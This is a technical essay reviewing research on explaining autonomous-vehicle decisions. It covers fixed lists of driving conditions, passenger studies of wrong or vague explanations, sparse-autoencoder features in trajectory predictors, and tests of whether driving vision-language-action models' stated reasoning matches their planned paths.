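The words typical of each category suggest that some explanations didn't fit the categories. Zadeh and colleagues computed these words, and for rare or ambiguous categories, such as unclear traffic signals and unpredictable road users, they included "unknown", "reason" and "unclear". Explanations that a car stopped for an unknown reason had apparently been placed in these categories, although not knowing why a car stopped is different from seeing a broken traffic light.

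Two experts also sorted about a tenth of the explanations by hand.

| The models' category compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First expert | 90.37% |
| Second expert | 79.88% |
| Cases where both experts agreed | 91.45% |
| Label settled on in a consensus meeting | 60.22% |

Zadeh and colleagues emphasize the 91.45 per cent, which excludes every case the experts disagreed about. The 60.22 per cent appears to cover only those disputed cases. If all the figures refer to the same sample, the experts must have agreed on at least 85 per cent of it, since the models could match at most one of them in a dispute. The models would then agree with the final labels in 87 to 91 per cent of all cases. That is good for 32 categories, but "almost perfect" describes only the easier cases, where the experts agreed.

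The list achieves its wide coverage partly through broad categories. The explanation "The car slows quickly because the silver car was cutting it off" falls under "moving hazard evasion", which also covers animals and falling debris. Displaying that category would give the passenger less information than the General Motors function for a cut-in from the left. Another car moved to the middle lane because a vehicle was slowing in the left lane. The category for that was "vehicle following adjustment", which leaves out both the lane and the slow vehicle. Vague categories make high coverage easy to achieve, so a list's coverage figure means little without the category definitions.

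### Causes nobody expected

Even a list that covers everything people say about driving might miss what a network uses. Suppose the software tracks cars less steadily at one end of a filmed stretch of motorway, where traffic also tends to brake because of an on-ramp. A network trained on these recordings could learn to predict braking from cars that seem to jitter. Drivers don't brake for that reason, so no designer would write a function for it. The display would instead show whichever listed condition happened to hold, and that explanation would look sensible.

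This limit is the most serious for an engineer, because the faults worth finding are often ones nobody thought of. Attribution scores are less limited in this way because they cover every input. A high score for small sideways movements of a distant car would at least look strange to the engineer.

The test for leakage in a concept bottleneck also measures how much a fixed list misses. If the functions return the same values for many samples but the classifier's probability of braking ranges from 0.05 to 0.90 across them, something not on the list strongly affects the classifier's output. It may be harmless, such as the exact size of the gap, or it may be the jitter. The engineer has to look at the samples to find out which.

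A fixed list can still lead to surprising findings about the conditions it contains. In the Motional trial, "stopped vehicle" was an ordinary entry, and the researchers learned something from its high score on an empty road. But if the planner had stopped for a pattern of shadows and the list had no entry for shadows, the display could not have shown that reason.

### Wrong measurements

A semantic function can also apply a sound definition to incorrect data. Suppose the ego vehicle is in lane 3 of a motorway, but its software places it in lane 2. Traffic ahead moves at 16 metres per second in lane 1 and at 11 in lanes 2 and 3. The program treats lane 1 as the left lane and a car in lane 2 as the preceding vehicle, compares 16 with 11, and reports that the left lane is faster. But the lane to the passenger's left is lane 2, where the passenger sees cars moving no faster than the one in front.

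If the classifier received the same wrong lane number, the explanation may still be faithful, because the network could have predicted a lane change based on a faster left lane in its input. An engineer would want to see this explanation, since comparing it with the video exposes the error. But a passenger would read a false statement with no hint in the wording that it might be wrong.

For speeds, a program can estimate the doubt. Suppose each measured speed has a standard error of 0.7 metres per second, and two cars in the left lane average 1 metre per second more than the preceding vehicle. The error of the difference is

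√(0.7²/2 + 0.7²) = 0.86,

and if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the left lane is really faster with a probability of Φ(1/0.86), or about 88 per cent. A display that wants to be right 95 per cent of the time would have to wait for a difference of 1.4 metres per second. A wrong lane number is harder to handle because it doesn't shift the answer a little. It replaces one lane with another.

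### How passengers react to wrong and vague explanations

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested how wrong explanations affect people's opinion of a self-driving car. In the study, 232 people in the United States watched short videos of simulated drives, with explanations shown on the dashboard and spoken aloud. Each scene had three versions, in which the driving was identical and correct but the explanation differed. In one, the car correctly announced that it was braking for a pedestrian. In another, it gave the right action but a wrong reason, such as a cyclist. In the third, it got both wrong and announced that it was merging right for a cyclist.

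| Average rating (0 to 10) | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Share who would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All differences between versions were statistically significant. Confidence dropped by a further 0.45 points if the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident.

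Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower when the explanations were wrong, even though the driving had not changed. Inferring worse driving from a wrong explanation seems reasonable to me, at least when the explanations come from the system that drives the car. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake at the next corner. The inference fails when a separate program writes the explanations. If a semantic branch wrongly reports a cut-in, passengers will lose confidence in a classifier that made no error. This could happen often, since by the earlier estimate most of the General Motors branch's reports of cut-ins from the left could be wrong.

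The experiment probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. The participants saw all three versions of each scene, which made the errors easy to notice, and they had nothing to do but watch. A passenger reading a book might miss most of the errors.

Explanations in vaguer terms contain fewer visible mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset for three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride the car's explanations used only vague terms, such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign". On the other two the explanations were specific and contained recognition errors that did not affect the driving. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

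| Average rating (1 to 7) | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 explanations wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Frequent errors clearly made people more anxious. The paper's abstract also states that passengers felt safer with specific explanations than with vague ones when errors were few, but the difference is 0.04 points and not significant. In the data, specific explanations did about as well as vague ones when they were mostly correct, and worse when they were often wrong.

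An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), reports that specific explanations increased passengers' wish to take over. It shouldn't count as a second study, because it also has 39 participants and appears to describe two of the same three rides. Its mean ranks for perceived safety are 2.15 and 2.22, which would average 1.5 if participants had ranked only two rides.

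Merged categories could give passengers misleading reassurance, as the ride with vague explanations did. One participant felt less anxious because "vehicle" was correct where a more specific word might have been wrong. Others complained that the vague explanations were hard to understand or came at the wrong time.

Neither experiment included a ride without explanations, so we don't know whether passengers would prefer no explanation, or "reason unknown", to a wrong reason. The experiments also didn't test a reason that is true but irrelevant, like the faster right lane in the ambulance scene. Passengers can't catch that kind of error by looking out of the window, so it would probably upset them less, but that doesn't make it a better explanation.

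### The case for a short list

These results give some support to short lists, because they suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than a vague one. A program that reliably detects six conditions may serve passengers better than one that often confuses 32.

A short list is also much easier to test. An engineer can build a test scene for each of the 36 combinations that the General Motors definitions allow, but 21 yes-or-no conditions have 2,097,152 combinations. Even when testing categories one at a time, someone has to check up to 385 reports per category against the video to estimate each category's precision to within about 5 percentage points. That makes up to about 2,300 checks for six categories and 12,300 for 32, and a rare category such as roundabouts may not have 385 reports.

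Fixed wording also helps because "Left lane faster" means the same on every ride, so passengers can learn what it does and doesn't cover, and a company can publish its definition and error rate. Xu and colleagues add that a network needs far fewer examples to learn to choose from a fixed set than to learn to write sentences. A passenger can also take in one familiar phrase at a glance. This advantage is plausible but unmeasured, because none of these experiments varied the length of the list.

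None of this helps an engineer who is looking for an unexpected cause, and a company doesn't have to give passengers and engineers the same list. The passenger's display can use six conditions and "reason unknown", while the car records the full input each time that phrase appears. If engineers review a few hundred of these recordings and find an emergency vehicle in a fifth of them, they know to write a function for emergency vehicles next.

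## Reasons found in the model or written in free language

An engineer can look for causes missing from a hand-written list, such as jitter in the tracks of distant cars, by training a second network to split the driving network's activations into parts. Somebody must then name each part. A company can also use a driving model that produces sentences along with its path. These sentences can mention an ambulance or a fallen branch even if neither is on a list, but a fluent sentence may have little to do with the path.

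### Splitting an activation into features

A single unit of a layer is seldom a good reason for a decision. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a study of end-to-end driving models, gives the usual explanation that a network often learns more features than a layer has dimensions, so one unit contributes to several unrelated features. A feature here is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across the whole layer.

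Suppose a layer has two units and three features, with directions (1, 0) for a faster left lane, (0, 1) for a short gap and (0.6, 0.8) for a cut-in. To find the active feature, a program takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and picks the feature with the highest score.

| Activation | Faster left lane | Short gap | Cut-in | Feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | faster left lane |
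| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | short gap |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | cut-in |

In the last row, 2.0 times (0.6, 0.8) equals the activation exactly. Someone looking only at the first unit would have mistaken its value of 1.2 for a slightly faster left lane. The arrangement fails when two features occur at once. A faster left lane and a short gap together produce (3, 2), which gives scores of 3, 2 and 3.4, so the program reports a cut-in that didn't happen. A layer can hold more features than units only if few features are active at the same time.

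A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from the activations alone:

1. Run the frozen driving network on many scenes and store the activation x of one layer.
2. Multiply x by a table of weights W_enc that has more rows than x has numbers, and set negative results to zero.
3. Keep the k largest results and set the others to zero. The outcome is the list of features z.
4. Multiply z by a second table, W_dec, to get a reconstruction x̂ of the activation.
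5. Adjust both tables to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term of this sum is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the active features. Training uses no labels and favours reconstructions that need few active features, with λ setting how strongly. *Words in Motion* (2024), an earlier study of trajectory predictors, warns that this penalty needs careful scaling because it can switch off important features.

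### Twenty-seven thousand features

In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (2025), Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues applied the method to Wayformer, a widely used trajectory predictor. It takes the recent tracks of road users, the lane map and the state of traffic lights, and outputs several possible paths for one vehicle, each with a probability. They trained a version with half the usual number of layers on four public datasets and placed the autoencoder between the part that summarizes the scene and the part that produces the paths.

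The summary has 12,288 numbers. The autoencoder has 49,152 features, at most 128 of which can be active in any scene. After training, 26,999 features were active at least sometimes and the other 22,153 never were.

Replacing the summary with its reconstruction shifted the predicted path by 26 centimetres on average, about a fifth of the predictor's average error of 135 centimetres. The measure compares the path that was originally most probable with the closest of the new paths, so the most probable path may have moved further. Strictly, the features describe the predictor with the autoencoder inserted.

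To name a feature, Motzkus and colleagues looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly. Feature 21952 seemed to stand for dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement, and feature 7828 for a slight right turn along a curving lane. Feature 23899 responded to one particular scene, which suggests overfitting. For other features, they found no common property. A large image model can propose names when the scenes are photographs, but they had to inspect the traffic diagrams by hand, which they call tedious and costly.

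They then changed features partway through the predictor's computation and let it finish. The scenes that most activated feature 6958 all showed left turns. When they raised its value in randomly chosen scenes, the predictions shifted towards left turns and moved further from the original path than when other features were changed. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the output depends on the feature.

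It is weak evidence about reasons, though. "Turning left because the left-turn feature is active" explains nothing to a passenger, since the feature apparently represents the manoeuvre itself. The shift also occurred regardless of the scene, so the artificial values may have overridden information that normally limits the feature's effect. Setting the feature to zero in real left turns would be a useful additional test, because it keeps the values within their normal range.

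A display also couldn't show 128 active features, so selecting among true conditions is again a problem, and a larger one. *Driving the Wrong Way* describes a version that helps a little by training nested sets of features. A small set holds the general features and larger sets add details, so an engineer can start by naming the features in the small set.

### Testing a name with a semantic function

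Naming features by looking at their top scenes is unreliable, especially for a condition that is true half the time, such as a faster left lane. If a person inspects five unrelated scenes for a meaningless feature, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the left lane is faster in all of them. Among 27,000 meaningless features, about 840 would pass this test. With twenty scenes, the expected number falls to 0.03, provided that the scenes are unrelated and not moments from the same minute of traffic.

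A semantic function tests a feature's name more strictly, because it can check it on every scene, including those where the feature is inactive. Motzkus and colleagues report no feature for a faster lane, so the numbers in this example are invented. An engineer trains a sparse autoencoder on the motorway classifier's trajectory encoding and finds a feature whose top scenes all show a faster left lane. The engineer then takes 2,000 samples from different vehicles and runs the function "left lane faster" on each.

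| | Left lane faster | Left lane not faster |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 180 | 20 |
| Feature inactive | 820 | 980 |

When the feature is active, the condition holds in 90 per cent of samples, against 50 per cent overall. But the feature is active in only 18 per cent of the samples where the condition holds, so the name is far too broad. The engineer writes a narrower function, which is true when the left lane is at least 3 metres per second faster and the preceding vehicle is less than 20 metres ahead. The function is true in 210 samples, and the feature is active in 170 of them. Those 170 are 85 per cent of the samples where the feature is active and 81 per cent of those where the function is true. "Stuck behind a slow vehicle beside a fast lane" is therefore a much better name. Because the engineer chose both thresholds after looking at these samples, the count should be repeated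 on new ones.

The count still shows only that the feature and the condition occur together. To find out whether the prediction depends on the feature, the engineer has to set the feature to zero and see whether the probability of a lane change falls.

In this use, the functions no longer limit which reasons the engineer can find. A feature that fits none of the existing functions is the most interesting kind, because it may be the jitter. Someone still has to recognise the jitter in the top scenes and write a function for it, and a feature with no recognisable pattern in its top scenes will stay unnamed.

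### Models that write before they drive

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, produces text about the scene and then outputs a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, produce a single sentence such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" before the path.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call such text functional if producing it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the path. They first took two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning (which adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs), and had an annotator compare their texts for each of 200 scenes. The later version often predicted a better path even when its text was unchanged or worse, so better driving did not reliably come with better reasoning.

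A stricter definition divides the output into a chain: image, scene description, justification, decision and path. In a fully faithful model, each link depends only on the one before it. If someone replaces the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the path has to turn right, whatever the image shows.

Taken literally, this requirement is too strict for a useful planner. "Turn right" does not specify where the junction is, so a path computed from those words alone would probably leave the road. A more sensible requirement is that the decision determines the manoeuvre and the planner takes the geometry from the image.

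Such replacements are impractical to optimise directly, so Foutter and colleagues train on consistency between the parts of the output. They check five pairs of parts, and an output passes only if every pair is consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled examples, and a smaller model, Pinocchio, learned to reproduce those labels. Four people checked 100 examples, and Gemini's labels matched the majority view in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair.

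They then trained versions of a planner with different rewards on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. The results below come from about 20,000 German scenes.

| Consistent pairs (%) | Before rewards | Path error only | Match with expert's reasoning | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Scene description and justification | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
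| Justification and decision | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Decision and path | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Justification and path | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| **Average path error (lower is better)** | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

The justification almost always agrees with the decision, even before training with the rewards. Both are text, and a language model is good at continuing its own text. Most disagreements are between the text and either the image or the path. Compared with the planner trained on path error alone, Pinocchio's reward raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points but also raised path error by about 4 per cent. Almost four in ten outputs still contained at least one contradiction.

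Gemini supplied the labels for Pinocchio and also graded the final planners, so part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's mistakes. The human check doesn't rule this out, because it covered examples collected before any planner had trained against Pinocchio.

Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that a planner can be perfectly consistent and still compute its path without using the text. Their own comparison hints that consistency is a poor measure of whether the path depends on the text. They trained another version of the planner with a reward based on swapping in different reasoning, which targets that dependence more directly. It scored 43.9 per cent for overall consistency, practically the same as the version trained on path error. If the swaps had made its path depend more on the text, this measure would not necessarily have detected the change.

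### Adding a hazard and editing the text

To test the planners in rare situations, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, to each of 66 camera scenes. Gemini also judged whether the planners' text and path were appropriate responses to the hazard. The published percentages correspond to the numbers of scenes below, though Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes.

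| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Both, with the right connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trained to match expert's reasoning | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Trained on path error | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The paper's abstract gives Pinocchio's result as 1.6 times that of the existing policy, a difference of two scenes. The low totals are more informative. In one scene with a painted cyclist, Alpamayo generated text saying it would yield, but its path steered around the cyclist without slowing. None of the planners had trained on generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the scores only as a rough indication. Painting harmless objects into the same scenes would have shown how much of the planners' response was to the painting itself.

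In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) made the replacement that the strict definition calls for. They kept the images fixed, changed the model's text and had the model compute the path again. Any change in wording may shift the path, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. The table gives the remaining shift as a percentage of the shift when the cameras go blank.

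| Change to the text | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Replaced by meaningless characters | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Decision reversed with a template | 1 | 3 | 18 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what it said. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the text's meaning in all three tests that changed that meaning. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between Alpamayo-1.5 and the R1 version they tested is that Alpamayo-1.5 received reinforcement learning. This training can apparently strengthen the link between text and path, even if it doesn't always improve the text.

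Nineteen per cent understates the link because it comes from a comparison with blank cameras, and without images a model doesn't know where the road goes. Even in a perfectly faithful model, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" within a lane should move the path by about a metre at most. The average shift for Alpamayo-1.5 was 0.64 metres.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction named in the unedited text with the side on which the path ended. For AutoVLA, the two agreed in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. For Alpamayo-1.5 they agreed in 71 of 155 cases and for Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The curve of the road may explain part of the disagreement, because a car that nudges left within a lane bending to the right will still end up to the right of where it started. Foutter and colleagues guard against this by telling Gemini that sideways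 distance alone is no evidence of a manoeuvre on a curving road. Measuring the path's distance from the centre of its lane would show whether the curve is responsible.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in the text as a reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new text never mentioned the erased object, so the text did depend on the images. The new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text, but they do not report how often this happened.

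### A decision the path must carry out

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, restrict the decision to four speed choices so that a program can check it. Their rule reads the choice from any path over the next three seconds:

- STOP, if the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second.
- SLOW, if the speed falls by more than 1 metre per second.
- ACCEL, if it rises by more than 1 metre per second.
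- KEEP, otherwise.

This is a semantic function of the planned path. Each decision also has a target value, which is a distance for STOP and a speed for the others. The training labels come from applying the rule to what the expert driver did next, so they agree with the expert's path by construction.

Even with correct labels, a planner trained on recorded driving can learn to predict the path without using the decision, because each scene comes with only one decision and one path. Zhang and colleagues therefore add paths the expert didn't take. For a car at 8 metres per second, a program keeps the expert's route but changes the timing, so that the car stops, slows to 5.6, stays at 8 or speeds up to 9.5. It discards versions that collide with other road users or break a traffic rule. If a red light's stop line is 20 metres ahead, for example, only STOP and SLOW remain. Where several versions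 remain, the same scene has several correct paths, and the planner has to use the decision to produce the one that matches it.

They tested the model in a driving simulator against two earlier models. MindDrive outputs one of seven speed commands, which selects one of seven candidate paths. SimLingo produces spoken-style commentary. On the same ten routes, the stated decision differed from the motion as follows.

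| Model | Differs from planned path | Differs from path driven |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

MindDrive's figures depend heavily on how one translates its commands. Three of the seven commands are to maintain a slow, moderate or fast speed, and Zhang and colleagues count all three as KEEP. On the full set of routes, 63 per cent of all frames combine such a command with a path that accelerates. If "maintain moderate speed" means reaching a moderate speed and holding it, many of these frames contain no contradiction.

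Forcing the decision is a better test, and it supports their conclusion. When they imposed each decision in turn on recorded scenes, Commit2Drive's path followed it at least 99 per cent of the time and MindDrive's 27 to 30 per cent. MindDrive's candidate paths were nearly identical, so changing its command could make little difference to the path. When they changed SimLingo's commentary, its path followed the new version 32 per cent of the time, but it followed outside instructions 94 to 100 per cent of the time. The added paths account for most of Commit2Drive's advantage. Without them, its path followed every forced decision in only 32 per cent of scenes.

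For a passenger, the last column of the table matters more. The car makes a new plan at every step, so a display showing "slowing down" would have been wrong about the next 2.5 seconds more than half the time. SimLingo's commentary was a much better forecast, although it often contradicted the plan made at the same moment. Commit2Drive's driving score was 78.50, against MindDrive's published 78.04, but this difference is smaller than the typical variation of about a point between repeated runs of one model.

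The tests also don't show the reason for the decision. They show that the car slows because the decision is SLOW, but a passenger wants to know why the decision is SLOW. Red lights are a partial exception, because the program excludes KEEP and ACCEL when the model's perception detects a red light for the car's lane. An engineer can check the scores from before this exclusion, and if KEEP was highest, "because of the red light" is a faithful explanation of why the decision was chosen.

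A rule can also make the decision. Zhang and colleagues connected the planner to one rule for traffic lights and another for imminent collisions, without retraining it. The rules took over in 7,375 steps, and the path followed their decision in all but three. When a rule decides, the reason is known exactly because it is the rule's condition. The driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

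### Computed labels inside the text

Other recent models also put a closed set of decisions inside their text. *DriveMA* (2026) uses short "meta-actions" that summarize the car's coming motion. It derives them from expert paths, generates a meta-action before each path and checks by rule whether the two match. The small vocabulary evidently doesn't prevent good driving, since a version with 2 billion parameters scored 8.060 on a Waymo benchmark, which the paper reports as the best result so far. A version with 4 billion parameters scored 8.079.

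Foutter and colleagues' planner describes the scene and justifies its decision in free text, but it picks the decision from a fixed list taken from Alpamayo-R1, with entries such as "yield", "lead obstacle following" and "lane change left". Gemini assigned these labels using a chart of the car's speed and a drawing of its path, so a language model applied the definitions to computed quantities. SimLingo's commentary comes from 929 templates with 21 phrasings each, so it is also less free than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues reduced these templates to the same four speed decisions.

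Researchers keep using closed sets because a program can check them. Even Manalu and colleagues, who tested free text, first had a language model sort it into four speed choices and three directions. They needed this step to determine automatically whether an edit had reversed a decision.

A computed label can still be a poor description. Zhang and colleagues asked a vision-language model to review 600 of their decision sentences, and it flagged 26.7 per cent as contradicting the car's motion, although the rule had computed every decision from that motion. The model may have been wrong in many cases, but the rule's thresholds also produce odd labels, such as counting a car that slows from 8.0 to 7.1 metres per second as keeping its speed. The model found contradictions in 62.5 per cent of the dataset's original sentences.

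Most of these labels describe what the car will do, whereas the General Motors functions describe why. In the newer work, the perception facts in Commit2Drive are the most similar to those functions. A program fills in sentence templates such as "Lead vehicle: car 12 m ahead, closing at 3 m/s", with the time to collision and the time gap, and passes them to the language model before it decides. Including the measured values avoids the arbitrary thresholds of yes-or-no conditions, so a 28-metre gap is reported as 28 metres rather than as an open road.

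Zhang and colleagues prefer these sentences to free descriptions because of a test on another driving model, ORION. Its answers about imminent hazards contradicted its own object detection in 12.9 per cent of the frames they scored, and the answer was wrong in 84 per cent of those contradictions.

The templates also cover only objects up to 40 metres away, and no more than 3 metres behind the car, so the facts would omit an ambulance approaching from behind. But the model also receives images from cameras all around the car and could slow down because of the ambulance.
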